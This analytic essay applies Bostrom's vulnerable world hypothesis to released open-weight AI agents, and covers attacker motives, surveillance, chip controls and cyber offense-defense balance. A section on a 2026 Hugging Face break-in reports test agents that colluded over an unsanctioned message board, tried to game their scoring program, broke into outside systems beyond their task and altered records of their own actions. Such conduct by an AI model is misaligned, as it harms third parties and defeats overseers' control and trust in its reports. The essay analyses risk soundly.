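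Making an agent stop failing at tasks is harder than making it stop refusing them. If a plan has 50 essential steps and an agent completes each with 95 percent reliability, it will complete the whole plan about 8 percent of the time. With 99 percent reliability, it will do so about 60 percent of the time. An agent that notices its mistakes can do better than these figures. A modest improvement at each step can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, so past failures give limited reassurance.

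An agent may also do more than its releaser wants. Ordinary weapons can hit unintended targets, as NotPetya did when it hit Rosneft and Gazprom, two of Russia's own state companies. An agent can also adopt methods or aims that nobody gave it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways this could happen, including pursuing a badly chosen measure of success to an extreme, changing goals over time and seeking power as a means to another goal.

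MJ Rathbun's article was probably a small example of unrequested behaviour, and the change of model in Irregular's experiments was another. These cases make it reasonable to expect surprises from released agents, but are much weaker evidence that the surprises would be devastating, because an agent also needs the ability to carry out what it decides to do.

An agent that sought to keep running would have a reason to avoid devastation too, because it would need electricity, chips and repairs, which people provide. This reason would not apply to an agent that was indifferent to its own survival or that misjudged the effects of its actions. It would also weaken if machines could maintain the supply of power and chips.

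Given this uncertainty, h, the harm per success, is best read as an average over very different outcomes. Suppose 999 releases in 1,000 do nothing and one causes $10 trillion of damage. The average is $10 billion, the same as if every release caused as much damage as NotPetya. With 8,200 releases, the expected total is again $82 trillion, but all of it comes from about eight agents. Estimating h from the many harmless releases would miss the danger. As in "moderately easy bio-doom", the outcome would depend on a few successes, in this case by the most capable or most unusual agents.

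### How capable would an agent have to be?

Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control scenarios by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt the harm), though they don't estimate probabilities. A release would have to be both severe and persistent to devastate the world economy. NotPetya was severe, but Maersk had rebuilt its network within ten days. Most of the later infections by Conficker, which persisted for over a decade, did almost nothing.

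Maersk's experience suggests how hard that would be. If a company takes ten days on average to restore its systems, an agent would have to disable them again within ten days of each recovery, on average, to keep them down half the time. It would have to do this to most of the economy for more than a decade, while companies changed their defences and removed the agent's copies. Maersk said its shipping volume fell by only 20 percent during the outage, because employees used paper, WhatsApp and personal email accounts. An agent would also need to disable many of these substitutes.

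The harm premise would therefore become true for a single release if an agent could defeat well-defended organizations without human help, adapt faster than they recovered, and keep essential services down in many countries at once. It would also become true if an agent could get a highly lethal, contagious weapon made and used, even if the agent were then easy to remove. In both cases, the model would have to run on hardware that an agent with no owner could keep using.

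No evidence up to late 2026 shows that any downloadable model has either ability. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack on one company, which had no active defenders. Newer open models may get further, but completing that attack would still be much easier than disabling thousands of companies that were defending themselves. The premise that one release could do devastating harm is probably false for the agents that people could release in 2026.

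A less capable agent could make the premise true if many people released it. With 8,200 releases, each would have to do about six times as much damage as NotPetya, or the damage would have to compound enough to make up the difference. An open model that repeatedly broke into unfamiliar, actively defended networks and disrupted their operations would be a strong warning that agents were close to this level. Tests against passive targets can't provide that warning because they leave out the people who would restore the systems.

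## Who would release an agent, and how many are they?

The easy-nukes argument applies only if someone is willing to make the attempt. Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million, or over 8,200 people worldwide, belongs to the apocalyptic residual. He offers no data for this, but reasons that people are so diverse that someone is likely to choose almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating.

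### Evidence for one in a million

The number of willing people can matter more than the number of weapons. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) compares two imaginary worlds. In world A, almost everyone has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. In world B, only one such weapon exists, and a quarter of the population has access to it. Judged by the number of people with access, world B is safer by a factor of only about four. Estimates of how many people would use such a weapon differ by far more than that.

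Surveys of attitudes produce very high numbers. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* reports a finding by the political scientist Kevin Arceneaux and his team that about 15 percent of Americans gravitate towards chaos. The team defined this as wanting to destroy order and established structures to bring about a new beginning. That share is 150,000 times Bostrom's figure. But people can want to tear down a political system without wanting anyone to die, and very few of those who feel this way ever attack anyone.

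Researchers who study terrorism give much lower numbers than Bostrom. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, think it almost certain that "at least a handful" of the world's people will decide to exterminate humanity. If a handful means five, that is one person in 1.6 billion. The figures differ partly because Bostrom counts people who would destroy one city, and there may be far more of them than people who would kill everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman also give only a minimum, and like Bostrom, they infer it from human diversity.

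Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three beliefs that could lead a group to want the end of humanity or civilization. Some groups, such as Aum Shinrikyo, think a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin. Some extreme environmentalists think other species would be better off without people. A group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the planet with a few enlightened revolutionaries. The third belief is a form of utilitarianism that aims only to reduce suffering, which could imply that ending all human life would be a kindness. They know of no violent group that has adopted this belief.

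Even an explicit declaration is a poor guide to what someone will do. The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if pressing a button would kill millions of people, which closely fits Bostrom's definition of the residual. Linkola worked as a fisherman and is not known to have attacked anyone, but he never had such a button, so nobody can say whether he meant it.

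The best evidence would come from people who wanted to cause mass death and had the means to do it. Outside governments and armies, there are no known cases at the scale of a city. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambitions of those who wanted mass death have always vastly exceeded their abilities.

Airline pilots are a partial substitute, because their job gives them the means to kill hundreds of people at once. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster* lists three notable cases of possible murder-suicide: SilkAir in 1997, with 104 deaths, EgyptAir in 1999, with 217, and Germanwings in 2015, with 150. As a rough illustration, if there were 200,000 airline pilots on average over those 19 years, three cases would mean about 0.8 per million pilots a year. The true rate could be higher, because the list is incomplete, or lower, because the pilots' motives are often uncertain. Airlines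 screen pilots and check their health every year, so the general population might have a higher rate.

Murder followed by suicide is about as common on the ground. According to *On doctors’ accountability and flight deck safety*, the rate in Switzerland in 2001 was 0.10 offenders per 100,000 people, or about seven people in a country of about seven million. Such killers mostly attack family or close acquaintances and rarely strangers, so few of them would have wanted to destroy a city.

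These rates are annual, while Bostrom's figure describes how many people are willing at a given time. At one per million a year, about 30 people in a million would act over 30 years. The evidence therefore makes Bostrom's figure believable for acts that kill a few hundred people, but gives little indication of how many people would kill a million. Righetti's assumption for engineered viruses, 0.01 to 0.3 attempts per million people a year, is another judgement rather than a count, but it seems reasonable for a crime that also takes long preparation.

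Kallenborn and Ackerman are somewhat reassured that, for now, an individual would find it much harder than a group to cause harm on this scale. The members of a group usually have to share the same unusual motive. A capable AI agent could weaken this protection by doing the work that would otherwise require other people, so that one person with an extreme belief would no longer have to persuade anyone else.

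### Why halving the residual might help so little

If the problem is a few thousand people, reducing their number may not help much. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent.

Bostrom's reason is that nobody knows whether devastating civilization with a future technology would take one person, ten, or several thousand. He suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so that a technology requiring 1 to 10 attackers is about as probable as one requiring 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000.

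Suppose 8,200 people are willing and a programme reduces them to 4,100. If the technology requires ten attackers, there are still far more than enough. The programme prevents devastation only if the required number is between 4,100 and 8,200. That interval covers a factor of two, which is 0.30 of an order of magnitude, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.30. The reduction in risk is therefore

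0.30 ÷ m

where m is the number of orders of magnitude over which the required number might fall. If m is three, the reduction is 10 percent, and if m is six, it is 5 percent. With 8,200 willing people, a Type-1 vulnerability could require anywhere from 1 to 8,200 attackers, a range of 3.9 orders of magnitude, so halving the residual would reduce the risk by 7.7 percent. Halving the risk itself would mean cutting the residual from 8,200 people to about 90.

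This calculation assumes that enough attackers will certainly succeed. When each attempt is very unlikely to work, reducing the number of attempts helps much more. Suppose one success would devastate civilization and each of 8,200 people has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 7.9 percent. With 4,100 people it is 4.0 percent, so halving the number of people almost halves the risk. The agents that people could release in 2026 are much closer to this case, because they would almost always fail to cause a catastrophe. Reducing the number of willing people may therefore be most useful before a technology becomes reliable.

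Bostrom makes a similar exception for the years when only a small, identifiable group can use a new technology. Employers can screen a few hundred laboratory workers far more easily than governments can change the preferences of everyone on Earth. For AI, that period might be the months when only a developer's staff can access a model's weights.

### Ćirković and the causes of extremism

The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up on explaining the residual too soon. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he compares the residual to the richest one percent, a group whose membership changes every year. He argues that researchers should ask which experiences bring people into it, and he thinks living under totalitarianism is an important one.

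He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, she watches Red Guards beat her father to death and is sent to a labour brigade. She comes to despise humanity and invites an alien civilization to invade. Ćirković proposes that real totalitarian regimes and ideologies also radicalize people, some of whom embrace the regime's cult of death while others lose all sympathy for human beings. Governments could therefore shrink the residual by opposing totalitarianism and deradicalizing extremists.

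Ćirković also warns of a vicious circle in which governments that respond to the residual with ever more surveillance and policing may drift towards totalitarianism and so create more of the people they fear.

His evidence is thin and comes mostly from a novel. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire who has become a radical environmentalist. Aum Shinrikyo and the Unabomber both came from democracies. Totalitarianism may well produce some extremists, but nobody has measured what share of the residual it accounts for.

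Bostrom's arithmetic also weakens both halves of Ćirković's argument. If halving the residual would lower Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, a surveillance programme that doubled it would raise the risk only modestly. Ćirković replies that a smaller residual would at least buy time, and that even a Type-1 attack probably requires some minimum number of people. His proposal to shrink the residual is more promising where attempts usually fail, because the risk then falls nearly in proportion to the number of people who give up the idea.

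Neither writer can treat the number of potential attackers as fixed. Bostrom expects more people to consider an attack once the first one is widely known.

### Releases without a wish to kill

The people who might release an agent include those with ordinary motives, because someone who releases one may expect it to do no harm. Some people with such motives have already released self-spreading programs or let automated programs run with little supervision.

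Curiosity is the best documented of these motives. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet. He said he had wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security, and he had designed the worm to use little of each computer's processing time. But he misjudged how often it would reinfect the same computers, and it overloaded thousands of them. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late.

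Morris had the skill to write a worm, but he still made a mistake that he couldn't correct after releasing it. Someone who downloads an agent may understand it much less well than Morris understood his worm.

In an early case from April 2023, an anonymous person created ChaosGPT using Auto-GPT, a free harness that ran on OpenAI's models. The person gave the agent five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and attain immortality. They also let it act without asking for approval at each step. The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapons and took notes on the Tsar Bomba, the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested. It asked another AI agent for help, but that agent refused. It posted threats on Twitter, which later suspended its account.

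The agent caused no physical harm. It was never really released by the definition used here, because it depended on OpenAI's servers, so the company could have cut it off, and its maker could have stopped it at any time. The case is better evidence about people, since somebody told Auto-GPT to destroy humanity only about a week after it became public. But that person was probably joking or looking for attention, and must have known that the program had almost no chance of succeeding. We can't infer that they would give the same instruction to an agent that could carry it out.

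Far more people would release an agent for profit. Bostrom imagines a private action that saves each person a small part of their yearly income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt half of humanity. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, 1 percent is 20 hours of work, and an agent that handles routine correspondence could save that much.

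But an owner who wants money also has a reason to keep control, since an agent that keeps its earnings is of no use to its owner. Profit therefore gives people a strong reason to supervise their agents less and a weaker one to abandon them. Some people do find a self-supporting agent commercially attractive, since the makers of Automaton advertise an agent that pays for itself. A criminal might also cut ties with an agent to avoid being caught.

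Artists have other reasons to let a program act by itself. In 2014 the Swiss group !Mediengruppe Bitnik gave a program called Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin a week to buy items at random from an illegal online market, and exhibited whatever arrived. After it bought ecstasy pills, the police seized the exhibit. They later returned everything except the drugs and charged nobody. The program contained no AI model and the artists could have switched it off, but the work depended on their not knowing what it would buy.

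Someone has already released a worm as a protest. In October 1989, shortly before NASA launched the Galileo spacecraft with plutonium on board, the worm spread through computers at NASA and the US Department of Energy. It replaced their login screens with a message from "Worms Against Nuclear Killers" and pretended to delete files. Nobody was convicted. The author evidently wanted to alarm people without destroying their data, but staff still had to spend time removing the worm.

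Other people might release an agent for the agent's own sake. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He published conversations with it and helped it find a lawyer, and Google fired him. Lemoine didn't try to copy the model or set it free. There is no well-documented case of anyone releasing an agent for this reason, or because they think AI should eventually succeed humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it, but holding that view is very different from releasing an agent to make the succession happen.

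The worms in these examples are old and were much less capable than an AI agent, but they are still useful evidence about motive. The people who wrote them chose to release programs that would spread beyond their control, apparently without wanting to hurt anyone, so a count of the apocalyptic residual would not include these people.

### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions provide less protection when many people can each act alone, a problem Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose everyone in a group wants what is best for the world, and each person estimates, with some error, whether an action would do more good than harm. If any one of them can carry out the action, the person with the most favourable estimate effectively decides for the group, and that person is also likely to be the most mistaken.

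Suppose 1,000 people can each release a certain agent, and releasing it would be harmful. Each studies the question carefully and has a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that release is a good idea. The chance that all 1,000 hold back is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent, so the chance that at least one releases the agent is over 99 percent. On average, five of the 1,000 would release it.

The people who hold back cannot cancel someone else's decision to release an agent. If release were easily reversible, they could correct the mistake. The unilateralist's curse is therefore much more serious for published weights or an agent that nobody can remove than for an agent that its owner can stop.

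The calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently, but they read the same research, talk to one another and often use the same AI models for advice. If nearly everyone concludes from shared evidence that an agent is dangerous, the chance of a release falls. But a shared error could lead hundreds of people to release it at once. The chance also depends on how many people seriously consider a release, and most people who could launch an agent that nobody controls have no interest in doing so.

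Even so, honest mistakes could easily outnumber malicious acts. Prime Agent has been downloaded about 300,000 times. If each download represented one person and one in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, the expected number of would-be destroyers would be 0.3. If 0.5 percent wrongly thought that an uncontrolled release would be harmless or beneficial, there would be 1,500 of them, or 5,000 times as many. Both rates are illustrative.

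### The Hugging Face break-in

No person wanted the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, agents that had escaped from its cybersecurity test broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR and the research organization Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

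Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The test's designers had mistakenly given many of them impossible tasks, and these agents began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They thought it would check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately, but OpenAI had not included that check, so much of their effort was unnecessary.

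In their written reasoning, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the other agents' research into cheating. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. Their attempts to alter records of their own actions were meant to deceive the scoring program.

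OpenAI was slow to notice the attack, despite earlier warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists the company's ignorance of the attack among the main points of its report. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected unusual activity, which staff traced to an earlier run of the same kind of test, and they decided not to stop it. On 5 July they shut down an internal system after finding that agents had taken it over. Testing resumed two days later. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to connect the attack with its own test.

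METR's account is unusually detailed because the investigators read the agents' reasoning as well as their messages. But OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information. The investigators also spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the records. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

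The incident was a loss of control but not a full release, since OpenAI could still switch off the computers the agents ran on. But it exposes a gap in the easy-nukes argument, which counts willing people. There were none in this case, although Sotos's broader P would still include it.

It also weakens the assumption that willing attackers are rare and act independently. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Agents that run the same model share many of its tendencies, so a bad one can appear in hundreds of agents at once. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances, so we can't conclude that 90 percent would have joined an attack meant to kill people.

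Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, suggests combining the search for dangerous individuals with a second approach: imagining that a global catastrophe has already happened and identifying who would bear the most responsibility. The researcher Luke Kemp calls this approach "Agents of Doom". Applied to the Hugging Face attack, it identifies a large company running a routine test, which a search for misanthropes would not have found.

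### What kind of vulnerability the record suggests

Type-1 fits the record poorly. In a Type-1 case, the main danger would come from people who want mass destruction or at least accept it. ChaosGPT is the closest example, but its maker was probably not serious. The people behind historical worms, MJ Rathbun and the Hugging Face attack all had other aims.

Type-0 does not fit much better, because it requires the risk to be hidden. Morris's worm had a hidden flaw, but other people could have warned him that releasing it was reckless. OpenAI had seen agents take over one of its systems days before the attack on Hugging Face.

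Type-2b, the category closest to the ordinary-release view, best matches the recorded incidents on motive, since most of the people involved had everyday reasons for what they did. The match is imperfect because the worst incident so far came from one company with unusually capable models, and a few such companies competing would be closer to Type-2a. No recorded incident comes near Bostrom's threshold of devastation. The incidents are evidence of how people lose control of agents, but a future catastrophe could have a different cause.

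As releasing an agent becomes cheaper and easier, lack of motive should continue to limit deliberate attempts at mass murder, because few people want to commit it. It will do little to limit careless or experimental releases, which require only a mild interest and a mistaken belief that nothing will go wrong.

Motive also affects how much harm each release does. Someone who wants to destroy civilization will look for the most dangerous agent available and keep trying. A curious person or a business will usually give an agent a harmless task. If casual releases outnumber malicious ones by a thousand to one, the two groups do equal total harm only if the average casual release does a thousandth as much harm as the average malicious one.

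That ratio could change suddenly if models improved so much that an agent with a harmless task could do catastrophic damage by accident. At first, people would keep releasing agents for the usual reasons, because they wouldn't know the danger had grown. After a disaster, many well-meaning people would stop, but everyone in the apocalyptic residual would learn from the publicity that the method works.

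## What protection would the argument justify?

Some people will always be willing to do harm, and many more will be careless, so good intentions are not enough protection. Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world, meaning to change it enough that the vulnerability does not end in catastrophe:

- restrict technological development
- change people's motives, so that the world no longer has a large population with the usual human range of them
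- make preventive policing extremely effective
- establish effective global governance

He thinks only policing and governance could protect against dangerous inventions in general, and that together they would stabilize most vulnerabilities.

### From banning inventions to watching everyone

Stopping technology would mean ending nearly all inventive work everywhere, and Bostrom thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does support narrower limits, for example on research into enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce. More generally, he wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against. But if the protection is much harder to invent than the weapon, this approach only delays the danger.

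Changing people's motives would do little against a Type-1 vulnerability, because even a much smaller apocalyptic residual could be enough to devastate civilization. Bostrom also rejects secrecy, controls on materials and deterrence as general solutions, since all three would fail in the easy-nukes world.

Preventive policing can work whatever the weapon is, as long as the police can see someone preparing to use it and arrive in time. Global governance covers dangers that domestic police can't, such as states that gain by striking first or that refuse to police their own citizens. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single unmonitored country would endanger all the others.

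Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing with a hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard can watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Other people and programs watch the officers to prevent abuse.

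Bostrom calculates that surveillance of the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP if the price were about $140 per person a year. For 8.2 billion people, the total would be $1.15 trillion, still just under 1 percent if world GDP is $120 trillion. He assumes the $140 price and does not estimate when the system would become that cheap. He thinks lower crime might save more than the system would cost at that price.

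He also mentions that surveillance could help despots and enforce conformity, and that a bad world government might never allow a better one to replace it. But he says explicitly that he is not judging whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. His argument gives one reason for stronger surveillance and governance, and he says the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

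### The same remedies for agents

According to Bostrom, whether police can stop an attack in advance depends on how long it takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether an observer can tell them from legitimate activity. All three factors make the release of an agent hard to stop. Launching one can take minutes, and on camera it looks like somebody typing an instruction at work. An officer who read the instruction would still have to predict whether the agent would escape its owner's control, which even the owner may not know.

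False alarms would also be a serious problem. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, the authorities could wrongly suspect at most one innocent person in 10,000 to stay within that ratio. A method that wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent people would produce 10,000 false suspects for each plotter.

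The police would have more time to respond after an agent was launched than they would with a bomb. But the Panopticon is designed to watch people, and its cameras can't film a running agent. It also wouldn't have identified a plotter behind the Hugging Face attack, because nobody plotted it.

If the danger comes mainly from ordinary owners, Bostrom's analysis doesn't justify a Panopticon. He thinks most Type-2b problems can be handled without more surveillance, because the harm builds up slowly, the authorities can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few escape punishment. The equivalent for agents would be to make owners pay for the damage their agents do. This works only if the owners can be identified and the harm is small enough to repair.

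Changing motives looks more promising for agents than for people. A developer shapes the tendencies of every copy of a model, so one improvement in training can affect millions of agents, whereas nobody can retrain the apocalyptic residual. But a person with the weights can reverse the change.

Governments also have a reason to cooperate, since people anywhere can download weights published in one country. The leading open-weight model in December 2026 was Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would have left it available. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes draft Chinese rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. National export rules fall far short of Bostrom's global governance, which could compel every state to take part.

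### Glass, batteries and chips

In the easy-nukes world, every home already contains the materials for a bomb, and a bomber needs them only once. Even if the authorities saw someone buy a battery, they couldn't tell whether that person planned to build a bomb.

An agent's ingredients are easier to control at certain moments, such as before a developer publishes a model's weights. Only a few people can then decide whether the public gets the weights, and a government could require tests or a delay before publication. After publication, no one can withhold them from the public.

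Chips are easier to control for longer because a model needs them whenever it runs. Guan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, or roughly one for every 400 to 550 people. If monitoring a GPU cost the same $140 a year as monitoring a person, monitoring them all would cost at most $2.8 billion a year, about a four-hundredth of the cost of the Panopticon. This would still intrude on the business of companies that use the GPUs, but nobody would have to wear a camera.

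Monitoring data centres works best for very large models. Kimi K3, which K3.1 Pro builds on, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, weights of that size would fill 18 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting those chips would cost about $618,000 a year at November 2026 prices. Monitoring would miss smaller models that run on home hardware.

Cloud accounts provide a third point of control. A company that rents out GPUs can identify its customers, notice strange activity and suspend an account. A shop can't do this once it has sold a battery. Bostrom recommends stricter customer checks for biotechnology suppliers, and the same idea applies to cloud companies. The 2025 RepliBench tests by Black and colleagues provide some evidence that such checks can obstruct an agent. Leading models could rent cloud computers but struggled with identity checks.

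Those models are now old, and a person could pass the check for an agent before abandoning the agent. An agent could also steal compute or rent it from a company that doesn't check its customers. Customer checks are therefore unlikely to stop a determined person from launching one agent. They are more useful against somebody who wants to rent a thousand GPUs, and for finding the owner of an agent that has gone wrong.

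### Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing data

Developers can also make published weights less dangerous. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot found that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in two stages of training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed that material from the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

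Moonshot then compared the two versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version trained on the security material succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the published version on 81 percent.

Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. This could matter in a long attack. If an agent needed five successes in a row and each was independent, its chance of getting all five would fall from 61 to 35 percent. But the published model's 81 percent success rate was still far above the 33.3 percent that Kimi K3 had scored on the same test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot's filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

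Removing the data also did little to change what an attacker could download. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent, so an attacker could use that model instead. Someone could also train K3.1 Pro further on the missing material. Data removal would protect better if every developer of open models did it and it removed much more of the ability.

Moonshot says it does not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It judges this by comparing them with closed models. Maier reports Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro is weaker than some closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule gives defenders time to use the better models first, but it does not limit how dangerous an open model can be, because open models can become more dangerous every year while remaining behind closed ones.

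### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 a serious problem in PHP, the software behind about 70 percent of websites, tested how fast defenders could respond. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found the bugs behind it in 2024, but the bugs stayed in the software because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif used AI to develop working attacks and reported them to the foundation that maintains PHP. On 21 October the foundation published fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell.

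*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers first tried to exploit the flaw on 17 October and that mass activity began soon after the patches came out. By the morning of 26 October, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries. A researcher quoted in SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers that he had made easy to attack. But nobody had publicly confirmed a successful attack on a real organization, and one security company had withdrawn its claim to have found one.

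Whittaker concluded at the end of the month that website owners had largely averted mass hacking. The headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the attack as ravaging servers, which is hard to reconcile with the other reports. On balance, the evidence from the first weeks suggests that defenders kept pace with a dangerous flaw that AI had helped to uncover.

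They were also lucky. Adrian Sanabria, a security commentator, wrote that the flaws were very tricky to exploit and that the public attack programs did not seem to work. Calif and another company, Trail of Bits, had working ones but kept them private. The Firefox attacks that Ament and colleagues built with GLM-5.3 suggest that a flaw that was easier to exploit might have left less time.

The case is also a poor test of whether defenders could contain a released agent. No self-spreading agent was involved, and website owners had clear instructions about which software to update. PHP runs on old routers and other devices whose owners may never update them. Arghire (2026) reports in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw reopened a similar route of attack a month later, so even conscientious owners had more work to do.

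In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The lack of major damage can't settle this, because we would expect it whether the defence succeeded or few attackers could use the flaw.

### When both sides use AI agents

The PHP researchers used AI to find flaws before criminals did, but criminals can use AI too. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that in some kinds of conflict, including the search for software flaws, extra investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

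A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds a share p of them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, which number

100 × p × (1 − p)

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. If the attacker and defender each find 10 percent, the attacker has nine usable flaws. If each finds half, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90 percent, the attacker is back to nine, because the defender has repaired nearly everything the attacker discovers. AI agents that search cheaply and thoroughly could bring both sides to that level.

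The benefit to defenders depends on owners installing the repairs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes companies will invest in defence. If a typical machine has installed only a share r of the available repairs, the number of usable flaws becomes 100 × p × (1 − rp).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if owners install every repair | If they install 80% | If they install half |
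|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 | 50 |

If owners install only half of the repairs, searching for more flaws never starts to favour the defenders. An agent that looks for the least secure computers would therefore benefit from better AI for much longer than one that attacks a well-run company. Installing repairs on neglected computers may matter more than finding more flaws.

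The model leaves out several effects of AI. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they will often find the same flaws, which helps defenders who search first. But programmers who use AI to write more software also create more code that could contain flaws.

The protection needed also depends on how fast attack is relative to defence. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that a small change in this relative speed can have the same effect as a huge change in the number of attacks. For example, suppose a system has six layers of defence and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting through each before anyone notices, so one attack in a million succeeds. If faster agents raise the chance per layer to 20 percent, 64 in a million succeed, and the defender needs nine layers to restore the original protection. Defenders can also slow attackers down,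 for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern does not hold for every technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes their finding that missiles probably favour the attacker, and adds that even a very capable AI may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker AI. The case for keeping a model's weights private is therefore stronger when the model can help make a pathogen than when it can only find software flaws.

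### Objections to surveillance and bans

Using the easy-nukes argument to justify universal surveillance could lead to a government that nobody can remove. Bostrom quotes Sanchez's warning that compulsory cameras in homes, even after years of lawful use, would be hard to dismantle and too useful to a future government that wanted to abuse them. Bostrom replies that designers could make the system require approval from several independent parties for each use and reveal only the information an investigator needs. He also thinks a system built carefully in calm times may be less dangerous than one built in a panic.

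Some critics attribute a stronger position to Bostrom than he holds. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* described his plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A commenter objected that Bostrom himself discusses the dangers of surveillance, and the essay's author accepted the correction. But the fact that Bostrom doesn't recommend the Panopticon doesn't show that anyone could build a safe one.

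A different objection to banning open weights is that it would take useful tools from defenders and scientists. Moonshot argues that open models let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. Outside researchers also need open models to study the danger, as Air and colleagues and Guan and colleagues did.

Supporters of restrictions can answer that many of these benefits would remain if developers delayed releasing model weights. The researchers who examined PHP used models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), so their success did not depend on open weights. Before deciding whether to publish a new model, developers could give defenders early access and let outside scientists test it. The delay would still hurt organizations without access to closed models, and it could give more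 power to the companies that control that access.

The strongest objection in 2026 is that the argument's central premise is unproved. No downloadable model is known to be able to cause devastation, and a government that acts against every imaginable catastrophe will impose many burdens for no benefit. Bostrom replies that waiting for proof may leave too little time. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery could spread within hours or days.

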